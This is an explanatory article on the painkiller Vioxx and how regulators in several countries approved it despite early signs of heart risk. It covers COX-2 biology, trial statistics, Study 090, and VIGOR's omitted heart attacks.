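# Vioxx and the drug regulators: how reviewers in many countries missed the same heart risk

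## What Vioxx was and how medicines regulators reviewed it

Vioxx was the brand name of rofecoxib, a painkiller that the American drug company Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, mainly for arthritis. Regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Australia all approved it. On 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew it worldwide, after a trial showed that the drug raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. None of those regulators had taken it off the market before then, although a trial Merck reported in 2000 had shown signs of a similar risk.

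Over 80 million people took Vioxx at some point, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. When it was withdrawn, it had 2 million users, 400,000 of them in the United Kingdom, according to Singh (2004) in *Merck withdraws arthritis drug worldwide*. Annual sales grew from around $400 million in its first year (El-Malah, Gineinah and colleagues, 2022, *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*) to $2.5 billion in 2003, its last full year on the market (Merck, 2004).

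### A painkiller easier on the stomach

Rofecoxib is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), a class that includes aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen. NSAIDs reduce inflammation and relieve pain, and the epidemiologist Bruce Psaty (2004) told a US Senate committee after the withdrawal that they all relieve pain about equally well. A company with a new NSAID therefore had little to gain by promising stronger relief, but it could gain by promising fewer side effects. The older drugs irritate the stomach and gut, causing indigestion, sometimes bleeding and even ulcers, according to Testing Treatments' *Vioxx*, a plain-language account of the case. Some of the bleeds are fatal. Many people with arthritis take an NSAID for years, so a version that spared the stomach would have helped them considerably.

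The idea for such a drug came from biochemistry. Damaged cells release a fatty acid (arachidonic acid) from their membranes, and an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, or COX, turns it into the raw material for prostaglandins and related signalling substances. Some of these cause pain and swelling, while others help protect the stomach lining. Traditional NSAIDs block COX, so they suppress both kinds.

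Researchers then discovered two forms of the enzyme. COX-1 is present all the time and does routine work in the stomach, the kidneys and the platelets, the small blood cells that stick together to form a clot. COX-2 appears mostly in response to inflammation. This discovery led to what El-Malah and colleagues describe as the "COX-2 hypothesis", which holds that NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking COX-2 and damage the stomach by blocking COX-1. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain without harming the stomach. Rofecoxib was a COX-2 inhibitor of this kind, the second to reach the American market after Pfizer's celecoxib (Celebrex).

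The hypothesis was too simple because COX-1 and COX-2 also affect blood clotting. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which encourages them to clump. COX-2 helps produce prostacyclin, which discourages clumping. Doctors prescribe low-dose aspirin to prevent heart attacks because it disables platelets. A COX-2 inhibitor leaves platelets working and, as Psaty explained, reduces the prostacyclin that discourages them from clumping. Most heart attacks and many strokes begin with a clot that blocks an artery, so there was a biological reason to worry about thrombotic events (heart attacks, strokes and similar injuries from clots). A mechanism like this is grounds for a trial, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is in patients, or whether there is one that matters.

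Even the benefit to the stomach was less certain in 1999 than the theory suggested. Merck's early evidence came from endoscopy studies, in which doctors looked into patients' stomachs with a camera and counted ulcers. Sandra Kweder, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told the same Senate committee that these studies found significantly fewer ulcers with rofecoxib than with ibuprofen. But many ulcers found this way never bleed. In its approval letter, the FDA warned Merck that it would treat advertising as misleading if it claimed fewer serious stomach events than other NSAIDs without adequate, well-controlled studies to show it, or suggested that COX-2 selectivity made the drug safer than the trials had demonstrated. Merck's large VIGOR trial, already running by then, was meant to settle whether rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach events.

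### How a drug review works

A company that wants to sell a new medicine has to persuade a regulator that it works and is acceptably safe. The company, called the sponsor, develops the drug, decides which trials to run, runs them or pays others to do so, and submits the results for the regulator to review. The FDA says on its website that it "does not develop or test products itself", and the same words appear in an FDA overview from the time of the Vioxx withdrawal. Agencies in other countries work in broadly the same way.

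The FDA explained in 2002 that no drug is absolutely safe, and that "safe" means the benefits appear to outweigh the risks. The current version of the FDA text uses the phrase "known risks", which is more accurate because reviewers can only weigh the risks they know about.

In the United States, a team of specialists shares the review. According to the FDA, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical trials, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and supervisors in each discipline check their work. A project manager is the sponsor's main contact, according to the FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities*. For some drugs, including rofecoxib, the agency also asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The team then makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. If the decision is favourable, the agency and the sponsor work out the label, which is the official product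 information and includes warnings. The agency can require changes to the label later.

*Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a description of the American review process, says that reviewers are likely to redo or extend the company's analyses. A medical reviewer might test whether the drug works in a subgroup that the company never analysed separately, or might disagree about which patients belong in a calculation and run it again. Inspectors also visit the places where doctors treated the trial patients and look for invented, manipulated or withheld data.

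Reviewers can also ask the sponsor questions, and the two sides may correspond often. The FDA received the application for rofecoxib on 23 November 1998. Its approval letter lists the dates of 111 submissions from Merck up to 19 May 1999, 45 of them in March. The letter doesn't give their subjects, but some were presumably answers to reviewers. The submissions came during a six-month "priority" review, which the FDA grants to drugs that may offer a significant advantage over existing ones. Kweder insisted that such drugs face the same standards as any other.

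An agency that reanalyses a sponsor's trial data can catch a wrong calculation, a flattering choice of subgroup, and some kinds of fraud, but it can't learn about patients who were never in the trials. If the sponsor enrolled mostly healthy people, followed them for only six weeks, or chose a comparison that leaves the main question open, even a careful reviewer has only those data to work with. The reviewer can notice the gap and ask for another trial, which the sponsor will usually run. The agency then has to decide whether to hold back the drug until the results arrive.

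### Reading a trial: one invented example

Most disputes about Vioxx depend on a few statistical terms, which are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a company tests whether its new painkiller causes heart attacks. It randomly assigns 1,000 people to take the drug for a year and another 1,000 to take a *placebo*, a pill that looks the same but contains no active substance. Ten people on the drug and five on placebo have a heart attack.

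Each group has contributed 1,000 *patient-years*, which is the number of patients multiplied by the years each spent in the trial. The rates are therefore 1.0 and 0.5 heart attacks per 100 patient-years. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a *relative risk* of 2. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference.

Researchers can use patient-years to compare groups they followed for different lengths of time, but the measure can mislead. A trial that follows 6,000 people for two months has 1,000 patient-years, the same as one that follows 1,000 people for a year, but the shorter trial would miss any harm that takes six months to appear.

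Is the drug dangerous, then? With ten events against five, luck could easily have produced the gap. A 95% *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range around the result. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the range afresh each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true relative risk. For two groups with equal patient-years and with $a$ and $b$ events, a common approximation is to divide and multiply the relative risk by

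$$k=\exp\left(1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{a}+\tfrac{1}{b}}\right).$$

With 10 and 5 events, $k$ is about 2.9, so the interval runs from 0.7 to 5.9. Because the interval includes 1, the company could truthfully say it had found no statistically significant increase in heart attacks. That result would not justify calling the drug harmless, because the same data are compatible with nearly six times the risk. If the trial were four times as large, with 40 heart attacks against 20, the relative risk would still be 2, but the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 3.4, and chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

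Small, short trials provide weak evidence about heart attacks and strokes because the formula uses the number of events, not the number of patients. Psaty told the senators that a trial of pain relief in arthritis needs only a few hundred patients for six weeks. A six-week trial of 400 people amounts to about 46 patient-years. Even if all of them took the invented drug, one would expect only about 0.5 heart attacks. Researchers often need thousands of patients and several years to judge the risk of heart attacks and strokes with any confidence.

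Finally, suppose that the company replaces the placebo in the larger trial with an older painkiller, known as an *active comparator*, and again finds 40 heart attacks against 20. The relative risk is still 2, with the same interval, but there are now several possible explanations. The new drug may double the risk, the older drug may halve it, or the new drug may raise it somewhat while the older one lowers it somewhat. A larger trial of the same design would estimate the relative risk more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right. A placebo group would help, but it isn't always acceptable. Kweder explained that VIGOR had none because it would have left people with rheumatoid arthritis without pain relief, and they would have dropped out.

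A doctor with a few dozen patients on the invented drug would never notice an extra half a heart attack per 100 patient-years. Among 2 million users, the number taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it, a difference of that size would come to 10,000 extra heart attacks a year. (The rate is made up; only the number of users is real.)

### From application to withdrawal

The main dates, most of them American because the FDA's records are the fullest, are these:

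- 23 November 1998: Merck applies to the FDA for approval.
- January 1999: Merck starts VIGOR, which compares rofecoxib with naproxen, as Psaty told the Senate.
- 20 April 1999: the FDA's Arthritis Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, considers the drug.
- May 1999: the FDA approves Vioxx for osteoarthritis, acute pain and period pain.
- March 2000: Merck releases VIGOR's first results, with fewer stomach events but more heart attacks than on naproxen.
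- 29 June 2000: Merck submits VIGOR to the FDA, whose reviewers Villalba and Li give the purpose as removing the stomach warning from the label.
- 8 February 2001: the advisory committee meets on VIGOR, with Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001) before it.
- 11 April 2002: the FDA and Merck complete a new label that describes the heart findings.
- 27–28 September 2004: Merck tells the FDA that its placebo trial APPROVe is stopping and that it will withdraw the drug.
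- 30 September 2004: Merck withdraws Vioxx worldwide.

European regulators also learned of the decisive data from Merck. The company presented the data at a meeting on 4–5 October 2004, after it had withdrawn the drug, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMEA statement following withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004).

### When several reviews are several checks

A drug approved in dozens of countries looks as if dozens of expert bodies have checked it. When do reviews by several agencies count as separate checks?

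In engineering, redundancy means having several checks so that one can catch what another misses. Correlated failure happens when several checks fail on the same case because they share a cause of error. If four reviewers each have a one-in-five chance of overlooking a harm, and their mistakes are independent, all four will overlook it about once in 600 cases. But if all four are reading the same trial, and that trial was too short for the harm to appear, they will all miss it, and so would a fifth reviewer who read it.

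Real agencies fall somewhere between these extremes. Two teams with the same dossier can still correct each other. One statistician may spot an error that another missed, and one committee may accept a risk to the heart to protect the stomach where another would refuse. Sharing evidence limits them only where the evidence is flawed. How much protection the many reviews of Vioxx offered therefore depends on who produced each kind of evidence, which agencies could see it, and whether it could have revealed the harm.

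## The laboratory findings and small trials behind the approvals of 1999

The first approvals of Vioxx all rested on Merck's own trials.

| Jurisdiction | Date | Route | First uses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 May 1999 | Six-month priority review by the FDA | Osteoarthritis, acute pain, period pain | 58 Merck studies, including endoscopy trials |
| United Kingdom | 1999, on sale from June | National licence under mutual recognition | Arthritis | Merck's trials |
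| Other EU states | From 1999 | National licences under mutual recognition | Arthritis | Another member state's assessment of Merck's trials |
| Canada | 1999 | National review | Arthritis | Merck's trials |
| Australia | 1999 | National review | Arthritis | Merck's trials |

The exact American date comes from a later FDA review. Accounts of the Australian approval give either 30 June or October, and *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* (Langton, Hankey and Eikelboom, 2004) gives only the year. The month matters little, because *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* (Whitstock, Pearce and colleagues, 2011) reports that Australians took up the drug quickly only after the government began to subsidise it in February 2001.

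Rofecoxib was licensed in Europe through mutual recognition, as the European Medicines Agency confirmed after the withdrawal, and not through the centralised procedure, in which a single decision covers the whole EU. Under mutual recognition, one country assesses and licenses a drug, and other countries then issue their own licences based on that assessment unless they raise a serious objection. The later countries could ask questions, but they started from the first country's report, so there were fewer full reviews than European licences.

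The approved uses also differed at first. European agencies licensed rofecoxib for arthritis and only later for acute pain and period pain, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Etoricoxib*, a page about its review of a related drug. The FDA allowed all three uses from the start, at 12.5 or 25 mg a day for osteoarthritis and 50 mg for the two kinds of short-term pain. The difference could reflect European caution, or just the order in which Merck applied.

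### The warning from the laboratory

The cells that line blood vessels release prostacyclin, which widens the vessels and makes platelets less likely to clump. Thromboxane has the opposite effects. Older NSAIDs lower both, but their effect on platelets wears off. Low-dose aspirin affects a platelet permanently, because a platelet has no nucleus and can't make more COX-1.

Rofecoxib spares COX-1, so it leaves thromboxane alone, and its effect on clotting depends on which enzyme makes prostacyclin. When Merck began its main osteoarthritis trials in June 1995, the evidence seemed to point to COX-1. Vessel-lining cells grown in a dish had plenty of COX-1 and made COX-2 only in certain conditions, such as disease or the drag of flowing fluid, which is always present in a living artery. If COX-1 made the prostacyclin, rofecoxib would lack aspirin's protection but do no harm of its own. Psaty told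 the senators that in November 1996 Merck scientists expected more heart disease on Vioxx than on an aspirin-like drug, as the lack of protection would produce.

By April 1998 Merck knew of evidence that rofecoxib might promote clotting. It had worked with outside researchers on a human study of how COX-2 inhibitors affect the kidneys, and an additional analysis found that rofecoxib lowered the level of a prostacyclin breakdown product in urine. A similar study of celecoxib, the rival COX-2 inhibitor, had the same result. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*, prepared in January 2005 after the withdrawal, describes both studies and puts the reduction at 50–70%, about the same as with older NSAIDs. Unlike rofecoxib, however, the older drugs also suppressed thromboxane. If the missing prostacyclin came from blood vessels, rofecoxib would therefore make clotting more likely.

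A urine test measures prostacyclin made throughout the body, including in the lungs, so it could not show whether the arteries were the source. Merck's laboratories later found signs in rabbits and dogs that arteries rely on COX-1 to make prostacyclin, and in 2005 the company still regarded the source as unsettled.

Merck put the prostacyclin data in its 1998 application, so the FDA could see them. The worry also reached doctors through *Rofecoxib Tablets and Oral Suspension*, a newsletter article that cites the May 1999 label and lists the balance between prostacyclin and thromboxane among the unknowns of long-term use.

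In the second half of 1998, Merck set up panels of outside specialists to judge suspected thrombotic events in its later COX-2 trials without knowing which drug each patient had taken. The company gave three reasons: COX-2 inhibitors might promote clots, some older NSAIDs might prevent them, and COX-2 inhibitors might even protect the heart by making fatty deposits in arteries less likely to rupture. The panels came too late for the osteoarthritis trials in the application, so Merck relied on the trial doctors' own reports of those events.

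### The patients Merck had studied

Sources differ on how many patients in the application took Vioxx. Kweder gave the number as about 5,000. Psaty, citing specific pages of the FDA medical officer's review, counted 3,629 out of 5,771 patients in 58 studies. Merck's analysis of heart and stroke risk used eight osteoarthritis trials in which 3,357 patients took Vioxx, which is much closer to Psaty's count than to Kweder's.

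Few of the patients in the trials took rofecoxib for long. According to the medical officer's review, 371 patients had taken 12.5 mg and 381 had taken 25 mg for more than a year, and 272 had taken 50 mg for at least six months. In Merck's analysis, 3,357 people started rofecoxib, and 2,074 remained under observation at two months, 1,169 at six months and 786 at a year. Many of the others had finished their trials rather than dropped out, since several trials lasted only six weeks.

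The comparison groups were even smaller. Six of the eight trials had a placebo group, but together these groups contributed only 156 patient-years, compared with 516 for rofecoxib over the same periods. Merck had more data comparing rofecoxib with older NSAIDs (mainly ibuprofen and diclofenac), totaling 1,657 patient-years on rofecoxib and 706 on the older drugs.

Merck also left out many of the people most likely to have a heart attack. Many of the studies excluded patients on aspirin, who often take it because of heart disease. Whitstock and colleagues examined 14 reports of rofecoxib trials that were available in Australia before February 2001, a set that probably overlaps heavily with the 1999 application. The osteoarthritis trials excluded people who had severe angina or heart failure, needed anticoagulants, or had had a stroke or mini-stroke in the previous two years. The rheumatoid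 arthritis trials also excluded anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous year.

Whitstock and colleagues list high blood pressure as a reason for exclusion too, even when treatment had controlled it. That can't have been true across the programme, because about 39% of the patients in Merck's analysis had a history of it. About a fifth had either two or more risk factors for heart disease or symptoms from narrowed arteries. But only 7.7% of those on rofecoxib had such symptoms, whereas Psaty cited a study of ordinary Vioxx users in which 42% had a history of major cardiovascular disease. The two definitions may differ, but only a very large difference between them could explain the gap.

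The short trials revealed some common side effects. In the osteoarthritis trials, doctors reported high blood pressure in 2.2% of patients on placebo, 3.5% on ibuprofen and 3.0% on diclofenac. On rofecoxib, they reported it in 4.4% of patients at 12.5 mg, 5.5% at 25 mg and 10.1% at 50 mg. Swelling from retained fluid also became more common as the dose rose. Merck held that NSAIDs in general have these effects and that the lower doses were similar to the older drugs. Both points were fair, but raised blood pressure makes heart attacks and strokes more likely, so the reviewers had a second biological reason for concern.

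### Why a doubling could go unseen

Those placebo groups could provide little information about heart attacks, as an illustrative calculation shows. It assumes that patients like these have 0.5 heart attacks per 100 patient-years without the drug. This is a reasonable middle value, since Psaty quoted rates among naproxen users of 0.15 in VIGOR and 1.16 in the community.

With 156 patient-years on placebo, one would expect 0.8 heart attacks. With 516 on rofecoxib, one would expect 2.6 if the drug were harmless and 5.2 if it doubled the risk. A doubling would therefore produce about six heart attacks across both groups. Suppose all six happened to patients on rofecoxib, the most alarming split possible. The rofecoxib group had 516 of the 672 patient-years, so if the drug were harmless the chance of that split would be

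$$\left(\frac{516}{672}\right)^6\approx 0.2.$$

Chance would produce it one time in five, and no statistician would call that proof.

How large would the trials have needed to be? To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual 5% threshold, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly

$$D=\frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 2)^2}\approx 65$$

heart attacks in total. Here 1.96 comes from the threshold, 0.84 from the 80% chance and $\ln 2$ from the doubling. At the assumed rates, 65 heart attacks would take about 4,400 patient-years in each group, some 28 times the placebo exposure Merck had.

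The patients on older NSAIDs are less useful for detecting a heart risk than one would expect from their number. If those drugs had no effect on the heart and rofecoxib doubled the risk, the expected counts would be about 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 3.5 on the older drugs. The confidence interval around a relative risk of 2 would run from about 0.6 to 6, so the company could again say that it had found no significant difference.

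Merck got more events by counting strokes, angina and clots in the veins as well as heart attacks. Against placebo, 14 patients had events on rofecoxib and 4 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.06 with an interval from 0.34 to 3.23, which is compatible with a tripling of the risk. Against the older NSAIDs, 34 patients had events on rofecoxib and 16 on the older drugs, a relative risk of 0.92 with an interval from 0.50 to 1.67. This made a doubling of the risk relative to ibuprofen and diclofenac unlikely, at least over the months these patients spent in the trials. But if the older drugs raise the risk too, rofecoxib could match them and still be dangerous. This was plausible because the older drugs reduced the prostacyclin marker by a similar amount.

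### What the FDA's reviewer and advisers made of it

The FDA's medical officer saw signs of the problem before approval. According to Psaty's account of the 1999 review, thromboembolic events (his examples are heart attack and stroke) were more frequent on Vioxx than on placebo in the six-week studies, with 12 cases among 1,631 patients taking at least 12.5 mg a day and one among 412 on placebo. The officer thought it impossible to be completely certain whether the drug raised the risk, and wrote that "a larger database will be needed".

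Psaty called this threefold difference "a basis for concern", and it was, given the prostacyclin findings, but on its own it was very weak evidence. The approximation used earlier for the invented trial gives an interval of about 0.4 to 23 around this ratio. Even if the drug had made no difference, the placebo group would have had at most one of the 13 cases nearly a quarter of the time.

Merck's wider analysis shows how fragile the result was. It included 711 placebo patients, against the 412 in the medical officer's comparison, and found four with events, three more than in that comparison. Those three cases were enough to erase the threefold difference, so a reviewer couldn't treat either result as an answer. The two analyses may also not have counted quite the same kinds of event. The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, a trade-press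 report on the application, says the reviewers held back because the events were few and the doses and lengths of treatment varied.

Kweder later told senators that the original data "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke." Her statement is consistent with all this but easy to misread. She could also have accurately told them that the data couldn't rule out a large increase, and that the agency's own reviewer had asked for more data.

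The advisory committee met on 20 April 1999. By Merck's account, it reviewed the evidence that the drug relieved osteoarthritis, acute pain and period pain, and then the safety data, including those on the heart. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks and that the FDA should approve the drug. The Pink Sheet's *Merck Vioxx* reports that Merck presented 18 suspected serious stomach events among 3,357 patients on rofecoxib, 17 of them bleeds, of which Merck had confirmed nine. The committee was therefore comparing stomach bleeding, a familiar harm, with a heart risk that was still theoretical.

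The FDA told the public about the uncertainty about the drug's effects on the stomach in a talk paper released a day after approval (FDA, 1999). David Graham, an FDA drug-safety scientist, later testified that the first label did not mention heart attacks (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck and Vioxx*, 2004).

The FDA could have approved Vioxx and still required a placebo-controlled trial of heart risk to start at once. VIGOR, already under way, had no placebo group. The case for approval was that arthritis patients needed an alternative to drugs that caused serious bleeding, and that nobody had shown any harm to the heart. Psaty wanted large, long trials of any drug that millions of people would take for years. He cited the precedent of statins, for which the agency had demanded such trials partly because an older cholesterol drug, clofibrate, had reduced heart attacks but increased deaths.

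An FDA medical officer reexamined the original application after the VIGOR trial. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the American consumer group Public Citizen, the officer suggested that the short trials and low doses might explain why the first review had found no heart problem.

### Study 090

Graham told the senators that the FDA had missed an earlier and more specific warning. He said that before approval, Merck had run a trial, Study 090, that found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack with low-dose Vioxx.

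The FDA statistician Li records in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee* that the six-week trial compared 12.5 mg of rofecoxib with 1,000 mg of nabumetone, an older NSAID, and included a placebo group. Five patients on rofecoxib and one on nabumetone had confirmed thrombotic events, a broader category than the heart attacks Graham reported. The p-value was 0.123, meaning that if the two drugs carried the same risk, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight.

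The trial is interesting because it used a low dose, 12.5 mg. VIGOR used 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, so a doctor could hope that patients on ordinary doses didn't face the same risk of heart attack. A similar pattern at 12.5 mg would have weakened that hope.

The 1999 reviewers probably did not have these results. Merck's original heart analysis included only one nabumetone trial, a different one called Protocol 058, with a dose of 1,500 mg. Li's document discusses Study 090 as part of the review that ran from June to December 2000, after Merck had submitted VIGOR. Graham's date and the FDA's could both be right if Merck ran the trial before May 1999 and reported it later. In that case, the FDA approved Vioxx without a small piece of evidence that already existed or soon would.

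Graham mentioned the trial and then noted that the label did not mention heart attacks, clearly implying that the trial should have changed the label. Merck, by contrast, planned to combine heart events from many trials, because single trials would be too small to interpret. This is statistically sound when the trials are alike, but combining trials with different doses, durations and comparison drugs can hide a real difference.

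Six events were too few to justify a claim that Vioxx caused heart attacks, but they could have been grounds for requesting a larger trial at the ordinary dose, especially alongside the 12 cases against one in the earlier six-week studies. By the time the advisory committee met again in February 2001, the FDA's medical officer had noted a trend towards more cardiovascular events in both Study 090 and its sister trial, Study 085.

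### The same trials in other countries' files

Merck had one development programme for rofecoxib, so the other agencies almost certainly reviewed much the same trials as the FDA. Since 1990, drug companies and regulators in America, Europe and Japan had been working to agree on common requirements for applications, so that a sponsor could use the same studies in each place. It is harder to establish whether every agency also received the prostacyclin data, or had a reviewer who compared 12 events with one. Australia's regulator, for instance, didn't publish assessment reports at the time.

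Like the Americans, the Australians must have relied on the smaller studies when they approved rofecoxib and celecoxib in 1999. Langton and colleagues write that the Australian approvals came after large trials had shown less stomach ulceration, but the trials they cite, VIGOR and its celecoxib counterpart CLASS, both came out in 2000.

A national agency had one source of information independent of Merck, which was its own country's health records. Whitstock and colleagues later compared the list of conditions that kept people out of the rofecoxib trials with Western Australian hospital and prescription records for arthritis patients aged 65 and over in 1999 and 2000. Most of the patients in their sample had at least one major condition that would have excluded them. The method can't detect harm from a drug, and the researchers used it years afterwards, when the outcome was known. But it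 needs only the trial reports and records of patients who haven't yet taken the drug, so an agency could run such a check before approval and warn doctors that the trials provided little evidence about most of their older patients.

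## The VIGOR trial and Merck's explanation of its heart attacks

The osteoarthritis trials in Merck's 1998 application had only 156 patient-years on placebo, too few to reveal even a doubling of heart attacks. VIGOR had about 2,700 patient-years on rofecoxib and as many on naproxen, and the difference in heart attacks between the two groups was too large to be due to chance. Merck had designed the trial to count stomach events and included no placebo group, so nobody could tell from VIGOR alone how much of the difference came from harm by rofecoxib and how much from protection by naproxen.

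### How Merck set up the trial

Bombardier, Laine and colleagues reported the VIGOR trial in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The patients were at least 50 years old, or at least 40 if they took long-term steroids, and their doctors expected them to need an NSAID for a year or more. Their average age was 58, and four in five were women. The investigators randomly assigned 4,047 patients to 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day and 4,029 to 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Dummy pills kept patients and doctors from knowing who was on which drug. Median follow-up was nine months, and nobody stayed in the trial longer than 13 months.

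These doses made VIGOR a hard test of rofecoxib's effect on the stomach. Fifty milligrams was twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use, while the naproxen dose was the usual one for rheumatoid arthritis and below the maximum. If rofecoxib did less damage than naproxen at these doses, it would presumably do less at ordinary doses too.

The investigators excluded people who needed aspirin or an anticoagulant, had had a heart attack or bypass operation in the previous year, or had had a stroke in the previous two years. Aspirin irritates the stomach, so including aspirin users would have made it harder for Merck to compare the two drugs' effects on the stomach. Without aspirin, naproxen was the only painkiller in the trial that could have protected anyone against clots. About 4% of the patients who enrolled had a history of heart disease or stroke that met the FDA's criteria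 for taking aspirin, but they were not taking it.

The length of the trial depended on the number of stomach events. The FDA statistician Li records that Merck first planned to stop after 95 confirmed events. The FDA cared more about serious events, so Merck raised the target to 120, including at least 40 serious ones, and required at least six months of treatment for the last patient to enrol.

Heart events played no part in deciding when the trial stopped. Merck's outside panels judged them, but the company planned to pool them later with events from other trials, and the study design specified no separate analysis. Merck had set up the panels because it thought a difference in heart events might appear, so the cardiologist Eric Topol went too far when he complained in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that the trial's design had not anticipated heart problems. When Bombardier and colleagues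 described the panels, they mentioned only the possibility that older NSAIDs prevent clots, but Merck's reasons in 1998 had also included the possibility that COX-2 inhibitors cause them.

### Fewer ulcers, more heart attacks

Li recorded all the counts in the table below except those for heart attacks. The heart attack counts come from *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), an editorial by editors of the journal that had published the trial.

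| Patients with at least one | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed stomach event | 56 | 121 | 0.46 (0.33–0.64) |
| Serious stomach event (perforation, obstruction or major bleed) | 16 | 37 | 0.43 (0.24–0.78) |
| Confirmed serious thrombotic event | 45 | 19 | 2.37 (1.39–4.06) |
| Heart attack | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68–20.13) |
| Serious adverse event of any kind | 378 | 315 | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

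Rofecoxib caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, as Merck had hoped. If 41 patients took it for a year instead of naproxen, one of them would avoid a confirmed stomach event. Most of these events were ulcers that caused symptoms but not an emergency.

The balance looks worse for rofecoxib when only serious events are counted. Per 100 patient-years, patients on rofecoxib had 0.78 fewer serious stomach events than patients on naproxen and 0.97 more thrombotic events. Stomach and thrombotic events aren't equally harmful, so these figures can't show which drug was better overall, but patients on rofecoxib also had more serious events of all kinds combined. Twenty-two patients died on rofecoxib and 15 on naproxen, a difference that chance could easily produce.

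Only 24 patients in the trial had a heart attack, well short of the about 65 a trial needs for a good chance of detecting a doubling of risk. VIGOR detected the difference because it was so large, but the confidence interval is very wide, from less than a doubling of risk to a twentyfold increase.

Li concluded that there was "clear evidence" of more serious cardiovascular events on 50 mg of rofecoxib than on naproxen. Because the trial compared rofecoxib only with naproxen, a statistician could not conclude more than this from its design.

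### The comparison turned round

Bombardier and colleagues reported their stomach results as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, so 0.5 meant half as many events on rofecoxib. They reported heart attacks the other way round, as less common on naproxen (0.1% of patients, compared with 0.4% on rofecoxib), with a relative risk of 0.2 and a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.7. They did not give the number of heart attacks. Their data amount to 17 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, which makes the relative risk on rofecoxib 4.25, with a confidence interval from 1.39 to 17.37.

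Because the published interval was rounded to one decimal place, a reader who inverted it would have got 1.4 to 10, although the true upper limit was 17.

The pharmacologist Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (2021), found no reasonable explanation for the reversal and argued that it obscured how much more common heart attacks were on rofecoxib. He also calls the sentence the article's only statement on cardiovascular effects, which is unfair, because the result is also in the abstract and the article includes a subgroup analysis of it. A doctor who read only the abstract would have learned that the two groups differed, but the wording made the difference sound like good news about naproxen.

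The subgroup analysis seemed to support the same explanation. The 4% of patients who should have been taking aspirin because of their medical history had 38% of the heart attacks. Bombardier and colleagues reported that the difference between the drugs was not significant among the other patients. Readers could reasonably conclude that the problem was limited to a few patients who needed aspirin, and Merck told the investigators in its other trials to start allowing low-dose aspirin.

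But that comparison rested on only nine heart attacks against four, a relative risk of 2.25 (confidence interval 0.63 to 10). The FDA had better evidence because Li had counts of all serious thrombotic events, which were larger. Among patients with no need for aspirin, the relative risk of those events was 1.89 (confidence interval 1.03 to 3.45), so the excess was not confined to people who should have been taking aspirin.

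### Three heart attacks left out

The article's percentages rest on 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. In fact there were 20.

The three heart attacks were missing because the article used an earlier cutoff date for heart attacks than for stomach events. Curfman and colleagues estimate that the data with 17 heart attacks covered about 2,315 patient-years on rofecoxib, up to 10 February 2000. The full trial ended in March and covered 2,698. The article's stomach results came from the full trial, since 56 events at a rate of 2.08 per 100 patient-years implies about 2,700 patient-years. The article therefore included about 380 more patient-years in each group for stomach events than for heart attacks, and its methods section did not mention a separate cutoff date. During the extra period, the rofecoxib group had three heart attacks and the naproxen group had none.

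The authors submitted their manuscript on 18 May 2000. A memorandum of 5 July, which surfaced in patients' lawsuits against Merck, shows that at least two authors knew about the three heart attacks by then. That was at least two weeks before they sent in the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication. Merck gave the FDA the full count before the article came out, so for months the agency had a more complete record than any doctor who relied on the journal. The FDA posted a review with all 20 heart attacks on 8 February 2001.

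Like the doctors, most of the authors did not know about the additional events when the paper was published. One of them, the rheumatologist Thomas Schnitzer, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that investigators outside Merck learned of the events only six months after publication. If he remembered correctly, the figures had by then been on the FDA's website for about three months. He added that the investigators arguably had no need to know, because heart events were not part of the predefined study.

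The journal's editors disagreed. In December 2005 Curfman and colleagues wrote that the omission had made some of the article's calculations and conclusions incorrect. They argued that it understated the difference in risk and made patients who needed aspirin look different from those who did not. They had also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before it was submitted. They asked the authors for a correction.

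The authors outside Merck replied in 2006 that they had followed the trial's rules and that three more heart attacks did not change their conclusions. Two Merck authors sent a separate response. The editors answered that leaving the data out had skewed the results, and they reaffirmed their concern.

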